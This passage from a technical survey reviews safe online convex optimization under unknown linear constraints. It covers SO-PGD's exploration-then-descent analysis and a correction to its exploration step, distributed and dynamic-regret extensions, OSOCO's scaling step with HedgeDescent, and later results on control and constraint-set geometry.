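where $x^s$ is the safe starting action, $b_{\min}=\min_i(b_i-a_i^\top x^s)$ is its slack and $\zeta_t$ is a fresh random vector with mean zero and length at most 1. Its coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance $\sigma_\zeta^2$, so the plays spread out in every direction around the starting action.

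The learner then estimates the rows of $A$ by regularised least squares and computes the pessimistic set $\mathcal P$ from the first $T_0$ readings. From here on it runs projected gradient descent,

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal P}\big(x_t-\eta\nabla f_t(x_t)\big),\qquad \eta=\frac{2L}{G\sqrt T},$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal P}$ returns the nearest point of $\mathcal P$. The learner never updates $\mathcal P$ again. It still receives a constraint reading in each round, but it makes no use of it.

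### Where the rate comes from

Let $x^*$ be the best safe action in hindsight and $\hat x^*$ the point of $\mathcal P$ nearest to it. The regret splits into three sums:

$$R_T=\sum_{t\le T_0}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(x^*)\big]+\sum_{t>T_0}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(\hat x^*)\big]+\sum_{t>T_0}\big[f_t(\hat x^*)-f_t(x^*)\big].$$

They are the regret from exploring, from descending towards the best action in $\mathcal P$, and from optimising over a set that is too small.

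Each exploration round adds at most $2LG$ to the regret, because any two actions are at most $2L$ apart and the losses change by at most $G$ per unit of distance. The $T_0$ exploration rounds together add at most $2LGT_0$.

The cost of descending follows from the standard analysis. Projecting onto a convex set that contains $\hat x^*$ never increases the distance to $\hat x^*$. Expanding the squared distance after one step and rearranging gives

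$$\nabla f_t(x_t)^\top(x_t-\hat x^*)\le\frac{\|x_t-\hat x^*\|^2-\|x_{t+1}-\hat x^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

and by convexity the left side is at least $f_t(x_t)-f_t(\hat x^*)$. When we add up the rounds, the distances cancel except at the two ends. This leaves at most $2L^2/\eta+\eta G^2T/2$, which equals $2LG\sqrt T$ for the chosen step size.

For the cost of the small set, the proof has to bound the distance from $x^*$ to $\mathcal P$. Chaudhary and Kalathil do this with a shrunk polytope, an idea they take from Fereydounian and colleagues. It contains the actions that satisfy every true limit with a margin $\tau$:

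$$\mathcal X^s_{\rm in}=\{x:\ a_i^\top x+\tau\le b_i\ \text{for all } i\}.$$

The learner cannot compute this set, since it does not know the $a_i$, and it does not need to. The pessimistic constraint value of an action exceeds the true value by at most $2\beta_{T_0}\|x\|_{V_{T_0}^{-1}}$, which is at most $2\beta_{T_0}L/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_{T_0})}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ denotes the smallest eigenvalue. With $\tau$ equal to this last expression, every action in the shrunk polytope passes the pessimistic test, so $\mathcal P$ contains the shrunk polytope. The distance from $x^*$ to $\mathcal P$ is therefore no larger than its distance to the shrunk polytope, and the lemma bounds that distance by

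$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\tau}{C(A,b)}$$

for a positive constant $C(A,b)$ that depends only on the shape of the true safe set.

The constant depends on how sharp the corners are. In two dimensions, with rows of length 1, moving both sides of a right-angled corner inwards by $\tau$ moves the corner by $1.4\tau$, while a 10-degree corner moves by $11.5\tau$. A cruder argument avoids the unknown constant. The point a fraction $\tau/b_{\min}$ of the way from $x^*$ to $x^s$ satisfies each constraint with a margin of at least $\tau$, so it is in the shrunk polytope, and it is at most $2L\tau/b_{\min}$ away from $x^*$.

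After $T_0$ random plays, the smallest eigenvalue of $V_{T_0}$ is at least $\lambda+\gamma^2\sigma_\zeta^2T_0/2$ with high probability. The margin $\tau$ therefore shrinks at rate $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, and the extra loss from restricting play to the small set is of order $T/\sqrt{T_0}$ over the whole run.

Only the costs of exploring and of the small set depend on $T_0$. The trade-off between them is the one that Safe-LUCB faces with a zero gap, so they again balance at $T_0=T^{2/3}$, where both are of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, they add up to 20,000 at this length, compared with about 32,600 if the learner explores for only 1,000 rounds and about 103,000 if it explores for 100,000. The $\sqrt T$ cost of gradient descent, only 1,000 here, hardly matters. With $T_0=T^{2/3}$ the full bound is

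$$R_T\le 2LG\,T^{2/3}+2LG\sqrt T+\frac{LG\sqrt{8d}\,\beta_T}{C(A,b)\,\gamma\,\sigma_\zeta}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The guarantee holds only for horizons above a threshold that rises steeply as the slack shrinks. Chaudhary and Kalathil state it with probability $1-\delta$, but their proof gives $1-2\delta$ because it needs both the confidence sets and the eigenvalue bound to hold. Running the algorithm with $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$ gives the stated probability.

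### An error in the exploration step

The safety claim for the first $T_0$ rounds is wrong in some cases. Take one-dimensional actions with the safe set $[-1,0]$, so that the two constraints are $x\le0$ and $-x\le1$. Both rows have length 1, so $S=1$. The starting action $-0.5$ has slack 0.5 on both sides, which gives $\gamma=0.5$. If $\zeta_t=1$, the learner plays

$$0.5\times(-0.5)+0.5\times1=0.25,$$

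which is outside the safe set. If $\zeta_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which the assumptions allow, the learner breaks the limit in about half of all exploration rounds.

The violation comes from the factor $1-\gamma$, which pulls the learner from $x^s$ towards the origin. In this example the origin lies on the edge of the safe set, and the perturbation then moves the learner outside it. In the proof, the constraint value of an exploratory play is at most $(1-\gamma)b_i^s+\gamma S$, where $b_i^s=a_i^\top x^s$, and this is at most $b_i$ if $\gamma(S-b_i^s)\le b_i-b_i^s$. Chaudhary and Kalathil replace this condition with $\gamma S\le b_{\min}$, which is enough when $b_i^s$ is zero or positive but not when it is negative. In the example, $b_i^s=-0.5$ for the upper limit, so the original condition requires $\gamma\le 1/3$.

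The fix is to play $x^s+\gamma\zeta_t$. Its constraint value is at most $b_i^s+\gamma S\le b_i$, so in the example the learner never goes past 0. The plays still have variance $\gamma^2\sigma_\zeta^2$ in every direction, so the eigenvalue bound still holds. The perturbation must also respect any limits imposed by the known set $\mathcal X$. Moving the origin to the safe action, as Hutchinson and colleagues do in their later paper, has the same effect because the two formulas then coincide. This shift at most doubles the bound on the size of the actions.

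The version that Chaudhary and Kalathil published at AAAI in 2022 has the same exploration formula and lemma, and it refers to the 2021 preprint for the proofs. The correction does not change the $T^{2/3}$ rate, but anyone who implements the published formula could violate the constraint during exploration if the origin is near the edge of the safe set or outside it.

### What the simulations test

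In the main simulations, the safe set was the square of actions with both coordinates between −3 and 3. The noise variance was 0.001, and the learner explored for 10,000 of a million rounds. One loss was linear, $c_t(x_1+x_2)+1$, and the other was the squared distance to a moving target, with $c_t$ drawn at random in every round. Over six runs, Chaudhary and Kalathil report that regret divided by $t^{2/3}$ levelled off near 20 for the linear loss and near 4 for the quadratic one. By the end of the run, average regret per round was therefore about 0.2 and 0.04, respectively.

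The theorem's bound is much looser. The paper does not state the slack, but with a slack of 0.5 and $c_t$ up to 2, the bound for the linear loss is about $150\,T^{2/3}$.

The flat curves are weaker evidence for the rate than they look. After exploration, $\mathcal P$ stays fixed, so with a linear loss the learner's average regret per round is roughly constant. Its total regret then grows in proportion to $t$, and regret divided by $t^{2/3}$ would eventually rise if the run continued. The curve is flat near the end of the run because the length of the exploration phase balances the regret during exploration against the regret after it at that particular horizon. Testing the rate would require repeating the experiment with several values of $T$ and comparing the final regrets. The linear loss is also an easy case, because $c_t$ is always positive and the corner $(-3,-3)$ is the best action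 in every round.

That corner does show why the margin matters. In one run, the least-squares estimate without a margin placed the corner at about $(-3.03,-3.03)$, so a learner using this estimate would have moved toward an unsafe action.

The main runs could not have exposed the error in the exploration step, because the square is so large that every vector of length 1 is safe, and so is every mixture of such a vector with the starting action. The preprint's test on a triangle with a corner at the origin comes closer to exposing it. The starting action was $(0.25,0.25)$ with slack 0.25, and the longest row of $A$ has length $\sqrt2$, so the lemma sets $\gamma\approx0.18$. No coordinate can then fall below about 0.03, and the exploration was safe, as Chaudhary and Kalathil observed. But dividing the constraint $x_1+x_2\le1$ by $\sqrt2$, which leaves the triangle unchanged, would raise $\gamma$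 to 0.25 and allow plays with a coordinate of about $-0.06$, outside the triangle.

They also used real hourly electricity prices to simulate a scheduler that divides work among five servers in different parts of New York State, and reported no violations in 10,000 rounds.

### Networks of learners and a moving benchmark

Chang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization*, extended the method to $N$ agents on a network. Each agent sees only its own part of the loss, and the goal is to do well on the sum. All agents face the same unknown linear constraint and know the same safe starting action.

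Every agent explores for $T_0$ rounds as in SO-PGD. The agents then exchange messages with their neighbours for a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with $T$, until each agent's least-squares estimate is nearly what it would be with all the agents' data. As with the networked bandits of Afsharrad and colleagues, pooling the data shrinks the error by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. Each agent builds its own pessimistic set, takes gradient steps inside it, and replaces its action with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' actions. The average is safe because each agent's action lies in the true safe set, which is convex. The average may fall slightly outside the agent's own pessimistic set, and much of the proof handles this mismatch, again using a shrunk polytope that all the pessimistic sets contain.

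The exploration formula is the one from SO-PGD with a rescaled $\gamma$, and it fails on the same example. The same repair works.

Chang and colleagues also use a harder benchmark. Instead of one fixed action, they compare each agent with the best safe action of every single round, $x_t^*$. The resulting measure is dynamic regret. No learner can keep up if the best action jumps about at random, so the bound includes the path length

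$$C_T^*=\sum_{t=2}^T\|x_t^*-x_{t-1}^*\|,$$

the total distance that the best action travels. For convex losses they prove dynamic regret of order

$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T}+T^{1/3}C_T^*.$$

If the best action never moves, this bound matches the rate of SO-PGD up to logarithmic factors. The bound is sublinear only if the path length grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the best action must therefore move less than about 0.01 per round on average.

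The factor $T^{1/3}$ comes from the choice of step size $\eta$. Apart from the regret due to estimating the constraint, the proof gives a regret bound of order $(1+C_T^*)/\eta+\eta T$. Larger steps help the learner follow a moving target but add regret when the target stays still. With a known constraint, Chang and colleagues set $\eta$ to order $1/\sqrt T$ and obtain $\sqrt T(1+C_T^*)$. When the constraint is unknown, exploration already adds regret of order $T^{2/3}$, so they can increase $\eta$ to order $T^{-1/3}$ without changing the order of the total.

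As a result, the bound can be smaller when the constraint is unknown, even though that problem is harder. With a million rounds and a path length of 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 20,000 for the unknown constraint and 101,000 for the known one. A learner that knows the constraint could take the longer steps too, so the smaller bound does not mean that not knowing the constraint helps.

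### Some non-convex losses

Chang and colleagues also treat non-convex losses that become convex after a change of variables, so that $f_t(x)=\tilde f_t(q(x))$ with $\tilde f_t$ convex. For example, when the action is a single positive number $x$, the loss $f(x)=(x^2/4-1)^2$ curves downwards for $x$ below about 1.15, but in terms of $u=x^2/4$ it is the convex function $(u-1)^2$. Earlier work by others had shown that gradient descent on $x$ then behaves almost like mirror descent on $u$, a version of gradient descent that measures distances differently. The two updates differ by order $\eta^{3/2}$ in each step.

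That error adds $T\sqrt\eta$ to the regret, while the usual cost of a short step size is $1/\eta$. They balance at $\eta=T^{-2/3}$, which already gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when the constraint is known. Exploring for $T^{2/3}$ rounds therefore doesn't worsen the rate, and the full bound is of order

$$T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log T}+T^{2/3}C_T^*.$$

The assumptions are very restrictive. Each coordinate of $q(x)$ may depend only on the same coordinate of $x$, and $q$ must map every compact convex subset of the safe set to a convex set. In particular, $q$ must map slanted line segments to straight segments. In two or more dimensions, only functions that stretch and shift each coordinate do this for all segments, and with such a $q$ the losses are already convex. As stated, the theorem therefore covers non-convex losses only when the action is a single number. The proof needs the property only for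 the sets that occur in it, so a weaker assumption might be enough. However, an estimated polytope with slanted sides would often violate that assumption too. With $u_i=x_i^2/4$, for example, the limit $x_1+x_2\le1$ becomes $\sqrt{u_1}+\sqrt{u_2}\le1/2$, which defines a non-convex set.

### Whether √T seemed possible

Chaudhary and Kalathil called a better rate without additional assumptions "an exciting open question" and planned to investigate whether $\sqrt T$ was possible. The only $\sqrt T$ results they discussed for safe linear bandits relied on a known gap. By then, Moradipari, Pacchiano and their co-authors had reached $\sqrt T$ without a known gap, for learners that receive readings of the constraint. But their proofs rely on a fixed reward vector, so that a learner that is optimistic about an uncertain action tries it and learns from the result. In SO-PGD, gradient descent follows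 the changing losses, which may keep it away from the directions in which the constraint is uncertain.

Two years later, Chang and colleagues still had a rate of $T^{2/3}$ and suggested adaptive techniques as a way to improve it. Neither paper proves a lower bound, so they left open whether the safety requirement made this rate unavoidable or whether it resulted from separating exploration from optimisation. In 2024, Hutchinson and colleagues showed that the separation was responsible, at least for linear constraints, by reaching $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ under the same assumptions with an algorithm that has no separate exploration phase.

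## √T regret by scaling down optimistic actions, 2024

SO-PGD spends its first $T^{2/3}$ rounds measuring the constraint in every direction, including directions that the losses may never lead it to choose. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this phase with Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimization (OSOCO), which measures the constraint only in the directions it chooses in response to the losses. Under Chaudhary and Kalathil's assumptions, its regret is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ and every action is safe with high probability. In concurrent work on a more general theory, Sridharan and Yoo also used a scaling step to obtain $\sqrt T$ regret for linear constraints.

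The idea comes from ROFUL, a bandit algorithm that uses its reward estimate to find the action that looks best in the optimistic set, then scales it down until it is certainly safe. When the losses change in every round, no such estimate exists, so a separate online algorithm has to choose the action.

### One round of OSOCO

The safe starting action is the origin, with slack $b_{\min}$. In round $t$, an online optimisation algorithm $\mathcal A$ chooses a target $\tilde x_t$ in the optimistic set. The learner finds the largest $\gamma_t\le1$ for which $\gamma_t\tilde x_t$ lies in the pessimistic set, then plays $x_t=\gamma_t\tilde x_t$. It uses the constraint reading at $x_t$ to improve its estimate of $A$ and passes the loss function $f_t$ to $\mathcal A$, which updates as if the learner had played $\tilde x_t$.

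This last step requires the learner to know the loss at points it did not play, whereas SO-PGD needs only the gradient at the played action.

The regret splits into two sums,

$$R_T=\sum_{t\le T}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(\tilde x_t)\big]+\sum_{t\le T}\big[f_t(\tilde x_t)-f_t(x^*)\big].$$

Hutchinson and colleagues split the regret into the cost of safety and the optimistic regret. The cost of safety is what the learner loses by playing the shortened action instead of the target. The optimistic regret is the regret it would have if it played the targets and ignored the limit.

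### Scaling and projecting

The learner could also move from the target to the nearest point of the pessimistic set, as projected gradient descent does. This gives the same action as scaling in one dimension, but in two dimensions the learner can get stuck.

Suppose the constraint is $x_1+ax_2\le1$ and the learner knows only that $a$ lies between −2 and 2. The optimistic set is $x_1-2|x_2|\le1$ and the pessimistic set is $x_1+2|x_2|\le1$. The true value is $a=-1$, and the loss in every round is the squared distance to $(1.5,0.5)$. This point is safe because $1.5-0.5=1$, so it is the best safe action, and $\mathcal A$ soon settles on it as the target.

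The nearest point of the pessimistic set is its corner $(1,0)$, so a learner that projects plays $(1,0)$. Because the second coordinate is zero, the reading does not depend on $a$. The pessimistic set therefore stays the same, and the learner loses 0.5 in every remaining round.

A learner that scales down the target computes the target's pessimistic value, $1.5+2\times0.5=2.5$, and plays 40 percent of the target, $(0.6,0.2)$. At first this is worse, with a loss of 0.9. But the reading now depends on $a$, and once the learner knows that $a$ is between −1.5 and −0.5, it can play 80 percent of the target, with a loss of 0.1. When it knows $a$ to within 0.1, it can play 95 percent, and the loss is below 0.01.

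Scaling keeps the direction of the target, so every measurement gives information about the constraint value that keeps the learner from reaching the target. If the losses never move the target in some uncertain direction, the learner never measures there, and its uncertainty about that direction doesn't add to its regret.

### The cost of safety

Take one limit $b$ and let $w=\beta\|\tilde x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty about the constraint value at the target. As in ROFUL, the target is in the optimistic set, so its pessimistic constraint value is at most $b+2w$. Multiplying the action by $\gamma$ multiplies this value by $\gamma$ too, so the largest safe scaling satisfies

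$$\gamma_t\ge\frac{b}{b+2w}.$$

With $b=1$ and $w=0.25$, the learner can play at least $1/1.5\approx0.67$ of the target. With several limits, the same bound holds with $b$ replaced by the smallest limit, $b_{\min}$, because the fraction increases with $b$.

This bound is in terms of the uncertainty at the target, where the learner took no reading. But the played action is a multiple of the target, so the uncertainty at $x_t$ is exactly $w_t=\gamma_tw$. Rearranging the bound gives

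$$1-\gamma_t\le\frac{2w_t}{b_{\min}},$$

which in the example is $2\times0.167/1\approx0.33$. Projection has no such link between the two uncertainties. In the example with the corner, the uncertainty was 1 at the target and 0 at the played action.

The shortened action is at most $(1-\gamma_t)L$ away from the target, so the cost of safety in round $t$ is at most $2LGw_t/b_{\min}$. To add this up, one needs a bound on the sum of the $w_t$, and the elliptic potential lemma supplies it. Write $V_{t-1}$ for the data matrix before round $t$. Playing $x_t$ multiplies its determinant by a known factor:

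$$\det V_t=\det V_{t-1}\big(1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\big).$$

An uncertain action makes the determinant grow a lot, and a familiar one hardly changes it. After $T$ rounds the determinant is at most $(\lambda+TL^2/d)^d$, which leaves little room for uncertain actions. If $\lambda\ge L^2$, each squared norm is at most 1 and hence at most twice the logarithm of the factor above, so

$$\sum_{t\le T}\|x_t\|^2_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}\le 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

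In two dimensions with $\lambda=L^2$, the sum of the squares over a million rounds is at most 53. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the norms is at most $\sqrt{53\times10^6}$, or about 7,300. The average norm is therefore at most about 0.007, so the learner can nearly always play almost the whole target. In general, the sum of the norms is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Multiplying it by $\beta_T$, which is of order $\sqrt d$, gives a cost of safety of $\tilde O(d\sqrt T/b_{\min})$.

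### Phases and restarts

The optimistic regret depends on $\mathcal A$, whose guarantee holds for a fixed set of actions, but the optimistic set changes with every reading. If the learner restarted $\mathcal A$ in every round, it would never learn anything about the losses, and its regret could grow linearly in $T$.

OSOCO therefore works in phases. At the start of each phase, it computes both sets and restarts $\mathcal A$. It keeps the sets fixed until the determinant of the data matrix has more than doubled, then begins the next phase. If the learner plays the same action in every round, each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before.

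The number of phases $N$ is bounded because the determinant can double only a limited number of times. If $\lambda\ge D^2$, where $D=2L$ bounds the distance between any two actions, then $2^{N-1}\le(1+T)^d$. For two dimensions and a million rounds, this allows at most 40 phases. Hutchinson and colleagues use the looser bound $4d\log T$, which is about 110 here.

If $\mathcal A$ has regret at most $C_{\mathcal A}\sqrt\tau$ in a phase of $\tau$ rounds, its total regret over $N$ phases is at most $C_{\mathcal A}\sqrt{NT}$. With 40 phases, this bound is about 6.3 times the bound without restarts. With high probability, the best safe action $x^*$ lies in the optimistic set of every phase, so the same bound holds for the regret against $x^*$.

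Keeping the sets fixed also makes the pessimistic set a little too conservative towards the end of a phase. Hutchinson and colleagues allow for a factor of 2 in the uncertainty, but the determinant inequality they use gives $\sqrt2$, because it holds for squared norms. They also bound the length of the target by $D$ when $D/2$ would do. Both improvements together would make their theorem's bound on the regret due to safety almost three times smaller.

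### A set with a gap in the middle

The algorithm $\mathcal A$ cannot be ordinary gradient descent, because the optimistic set may not be convex. In the example with $a$ between −2 and 2, the actions $(2,0.5)$ and $(2,-0.5)$ are both in the optimistic set. The first would be safe if $a$ were −2 and the second if $a$ were 2. Their midpoint, $(2,0)$, is not in the set, since no value of $a$ in that range makes it safe.

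Suppose the losses now pull towards $(2,0.5)$, but gradient descent starts near $(2,-0.5)$. With short steps it ends up at $(1.6,-0.3)$, the nearest point on its side of the gap, and stays there. The analysis of SO-PGD rules this out using the fact that projection onto a convex set never moves the learner away from the comparison action.

On a non-convex set the learner must also randomise. If it chose deterministically between two separate actions, an adversary could give a loss of 1 to the action it was about to choose and 0 to the other. The learner would lose 1 in every round, while playing the better of the two actions throughout would lose at most half as much in total.

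Hutchinson and colleagues first run Hedge on a fine grid over the optimistic set and get $C_{\mathcal A}$ of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Hedge draws an action from a finite list, with probabilities that fall exponentially with each action's past losses. The grid is impractical in more than a few dimensions. For a phase of 10,000 rounds, with $D=G=1$, it has up to 80,000 points in two dimensions and about $10^{28}$ in ten. An alternative, Follow the Perturbed Leader, needs no grid, but it must solve a non-convex optimisation problem exactly in every round.

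### The theorem and its constants

For $T\ge3$, $\lambda=\max(1,D^2)$ and the confidence radius

$$\beta_t=R\sqrt{d\log\frac{(1+(t-1)D^2/\lambda)\,m}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S,$$

Hutchinson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every action is safe and

$$R_T\le\sqrt T\,\Big(\frac{4DG\,\beta_T}{b_{\min}}\sqrt{3d\log T}+2\,C_{\mathcal A}\sqrt{d\log T}+DG\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

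The first term is the regret added by the safety requirement, and the second is the regret of $\mathcal A$ over all phases. The third accounts for unfavorable random draws, which affect only the losses, so the safety guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$.

The slack appears only in the first term. Halving it doubles the bound on the cost of safety and leaves the rest unchanged.

The constants in OSOCO's regret bound are large. With $d=2$, one constraint, $L=G=S=1$, noise $R=0.1$, slack 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound for OSOCO using Hedge on a grid is about 1.4 million after a million rounds, when no learner can have regret above 2 million. The bound for SO-PGD in the same setting is about 260,000, using the argument based on slack in place of the unknown corner constant. OSOCO's bound becomes the smaller of the two only after some 300 billion rounds.

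This comparison is between proofs whose constants are not optimized. In the two-dimensional simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, OSOCO had lower regret than SO-PGD and did not violate the constraint.

### HedgeDescent: 2d gradient descents in parallel

The simulations used a more practical choice for $\mathcal A$. The optimistic set is non-convex because of the minus sign in front of the norm $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, which is the length of the vector $V^{-1/2}x$. The length of a vector is at most $\sqrt d$ times its largest entry in absolute value. Replacing the length by this bound enlarges the optimistic set, and the larger set has a simple structure. An action belongs to it if, for at least one entry $k$ and one sign $\xi=\pm1$,

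$$\hat a_i^\top x-\sqrt d\,\beta\,\xi\,(V^{-1/2}x)_k\le b_i\quad\text{for all } i.$$

For a fixed entry and sign, these conditions are linear, so they define a convex set. The enlarged optimistic set is the union of $2d$ such sets. The example above has only one unknown number, so two sets are enough: the half-planes $x_1-2x_2\le1$ and $x_1+2x_2\le1$. They overlap only where $x_1\le1$ and leave the gap between them where $x_1>1$.

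HedgeDescent runs projected gradient descent separately in each of the $2d$ convex sets and uses Hedge to randomly draw the target from the resulting points. In the example, descent reaches $(2,0.5)$ in the first half-plane and stops at $(1.6,-0.3)$ in the second, and Hedge soon puts most of its probability on the first. Each round takes $2d$ projections, which is 20 in ten dimensions.

Hutchinson and colleagues bound the regret of HedgeDescent over $T$ rounds by

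$$DG\big(\sqrt{\log 2d}+3\big)\sqrt T.$$

Choosing among the sets therefore adds very little regret, and the optimistic regret has a better dependence on the dimension than with the grid. But the cost of safety is higher, because the enlarged optimistic set contains targets up to $\sqrt d$ times further beyond the limit, and the learner has to shorten them more. The total regret becomes $\tilde O(d^{3/2}\sqrt T)$ instead of $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$, a factor of about 3.2 in ten dimensions. Safe linear bandits have the same tradeoff between a smaller confidence set and less computation.

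### Keeping the limit in expectation

A second version of OSOCO guarantees $\mathbb E[Ax_t]\le b$ in every round. The high-probability version does not guarantee this, because in the rare runs where the confidence sets fail, the constraint value can be as large as $SD$, which could push the expectation above $b$.

To make up for the runs where the confidence sets or the draws fail, the learner tightens every limit by $\kappa=b_{\min}/T$ and sets $\delta=\min\{b_{\min}/(2SDT),\,1/2\}$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, neither fails and the constraint value is at most $b_i-\kappa$. The remaining runs add at most $2\delta SD\le\kappa$ to the average, so the average is at most $b_i$.

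The tightening adds very little regret, at most $GD$ over the whole run, because the action $(1-1/T)\,x^*$ satisfies the tightened limits and is very close to $x^*$. The smaller $\delta$ has a slightly larger effect. With a slack of 1, $S=1$, $D=2$ and 10,000 rounds, $\delta$ is 0.000025, which makes the noise part of the confidence radius about 27 percent larger than with $\delta=0.05$. The expected regret is still $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$.

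This version of OSOCO does not offset unsafe runs with cautious ones, although a limit on the average would allow it. With these numbers, the probability that it ever breaks the limit in the 10,000 rounds is at most 0.000025, so it also satisfies per-round feasibility, with a much smaller failure probability than usual. The guarantee in expectation is useful mainly because it extends to limits that vary randomly from round to round around a fixed mean.

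### Later uses of the scaling step

The derivation of $\gamma_t$ relies on few properties of the constraint. Zhang and colleagues state the scaling step for any convex test functions and any safe action $u$, which need not be the origin. The learner mixes $u$ and the target with weights $1-\rho$ and $\rho$. If $u$ passes the test with slack $\Gamma$ and the target fails it by at most $M$, then by convexity the mixture passes whenever $\rho M\le(1-\rho)\Gamma$. The largest $\rho$ for which the mixture passes is therefore at least $\Gamma/(\Gamma+M)$, which is the bound above with $\Gamma=b$ and $M=2w$.

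OSOCO assumes the constraint value of the safe action is known. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* drops this assumption for bandits. The learner first estimates the slack by repeating the safe action, as OPLB does. Later, it returns to the safe action whenever its uncertainty about that action exceeds a third of the estimated slack. Otherwise, it draws a random target and scales it back towards the safe action.

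Control problems are harder because each action also affects later rounds. In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model of control, the next state of a system depends linearly on its current state and the input, plus a random disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) studies this problem when the learner does not know the dynamics and must keep the state and input within linear limits at every step.

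The learner applies the scaling to the covariance matrix of the state and input. A normally distributed quantity with mean zero stays below a limit $h$ with probability at least 0.95 exactly when its standard deviation is at most $h/1.645$. Squaring both sides of this condition gives a constraint that is linear in the covariance matrix. The learner computes the covariance with the lowest cost under optimistic assumptions about the dynamics, then mixes it with the covariance that results from applying no input. Applying no input must be known to be stable and strictly safe. As in OSOCO, the learner recomputes the target covariance only when the determinant of the data matrix has doubled.

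The system does not reach a new covariance at once, so in each step the learner moves towards it by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt T$ of the remaining distance. Since there are few phases, the delay adds only $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ to the regret, and the total is also $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. Earlier work on multidimensional systems had reached $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ regret.

The two rates come with different guarantees. The earlier work assumes bounded disturbances and satisfies the limits for every disturbance that can occur. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh allow normally distributed disturbances, which have no upper bound, so they can only limit the probability of a violation in each step. If that probability is capped at 5 percent, a limit may be broken in 50 of 1,000 steps on average, which is far from satisfying the limits in every round.

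*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) treats a learner that must use a safe policy in each of $K$ episodes and moves through a sequence of states in each one. The method combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about the constraint, and offsets the pessimism with a larger bonus, as OPLB does. The paper first develops the method for a linear bandit, which has no sequence of states. In this setting, the learner falls back on a known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. If that policy has slack $\xi$, the regret over $K$ rounds is $\tilde O(d^2/\xi^2+\sqrt{d^3K}/\xi)$.

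For nonlinear convex constraints, Hutchinson and Alizadeh use richer feedback instead of scaling. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025), the learner sees the exact constraint value and slope at the action it plays. After each gradient step on the loss, it moves back just far enough to satisfy a linear approximation of the constraint, tightened by a margin of order $1/\sqrt T$. The gradient steps are short enough that each can raise the constraint value by at most order $1/\sqrt T$. This gives $O(\sqrt T)$ regret and keeps every action safe, provided the learner starts from an action with slack. *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a sharper regret bound.

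With noisy readings, the $\sqrt T$ rate depends on the noise being sub-Gaussian. Yang et al. (2025), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Observation Noises*, assume only that the noise has a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$, where $0<\epsilon\le 1$. They replace the usual averages with estimates that resist outliers and obtain regret of order $T^{(1+\epsilon)/(1+2\epsilon)}$. For noise with finite variance, $\epsilon=1$, this is $T^{2/3}$ again. A separate exploration phase would give the same exponent. After $T_0$ exploration rounds the error is of order $T_0^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, so the total regret is of order $T_0 + T\,T_0^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, and the two terms balance when $T_0$ is of order $T^{(1+\epsilon)/(1+2\epsilon)}$.

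Noisy readings also make slack in the starting action necessary. Aggarwal considers a learner that knows a safe action lying exactly on the limit and observes the constraint with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If an algorithm has $O(\sqrt T)$ regret on all such problems, then on at least one of them it exceeds the limit by a total of order $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$ over some stretch of consecutive rounds. This holds even for a single fixed linear constraint. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a million rounds, the total is about 370, ignoring constants.

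## Which constraint sets can be learned without a violation, 2023–2025

Linear constraints on a convex set of actions always leave a convex safe set. Other constraints can leave a set with narrow spikes, or one whose best part the learner cannot reach from its starting action. In *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) measure how much the shape of the set adds to regret. Sridharan and Yoo study when the observations a learner can safely make give it enough information for sublinear regret.

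### How much a safety margin removes

In the setting of Hutchinson and colleagues, the learner plays an action $x_t$ and observes a noisy response $y_t=\Theta x_t+\varepsilon_t$ with $n$ components, where the matrix $\Theta$ is unknown. The true response $\Theta x_t$ must lie in a known set $E$ in every round, and the reward is a known function of the true response that changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance. For example, a grid operator might know which voltages are acceptable but not how its settings affect them. The set $E$ can be any closed, bounded set with a nonempty interior.

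If the learner can predict the response to an action only to within $\Delta$, it can certify the action only if every response within $\Delta$ of the prediction is acceptable. This shrinks any set $D$ to

$$D_\Delta=\{y\in D:\ y+v\in D\ \text{for all}\ \|v\|\le\Delta\}.$$

The sharpness of $D$ is the greatest distance from a point of $D$ to what remains,

$$\mathrm{Sharp}_D(\Delta)=\max_{y\in D}\ \min_{z\in D_\Delta}\|y-z\|_2 .$$

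It bounds how far a cautious learner may have to stay from the best response.

A disc of radius $r$ shrinks to a disc of radius $r-\Delta$, so no point loses more than $\Delta$. At a corner with angle $\theta$, the nearest remaining point lies on the line that bisects the angle. A point on this line at distance $s$ from the corner is $s\sin(\theta/2)$ away from each side. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives a loss of

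$$\frac{\Delta}{\sin(\theta/2)},$$

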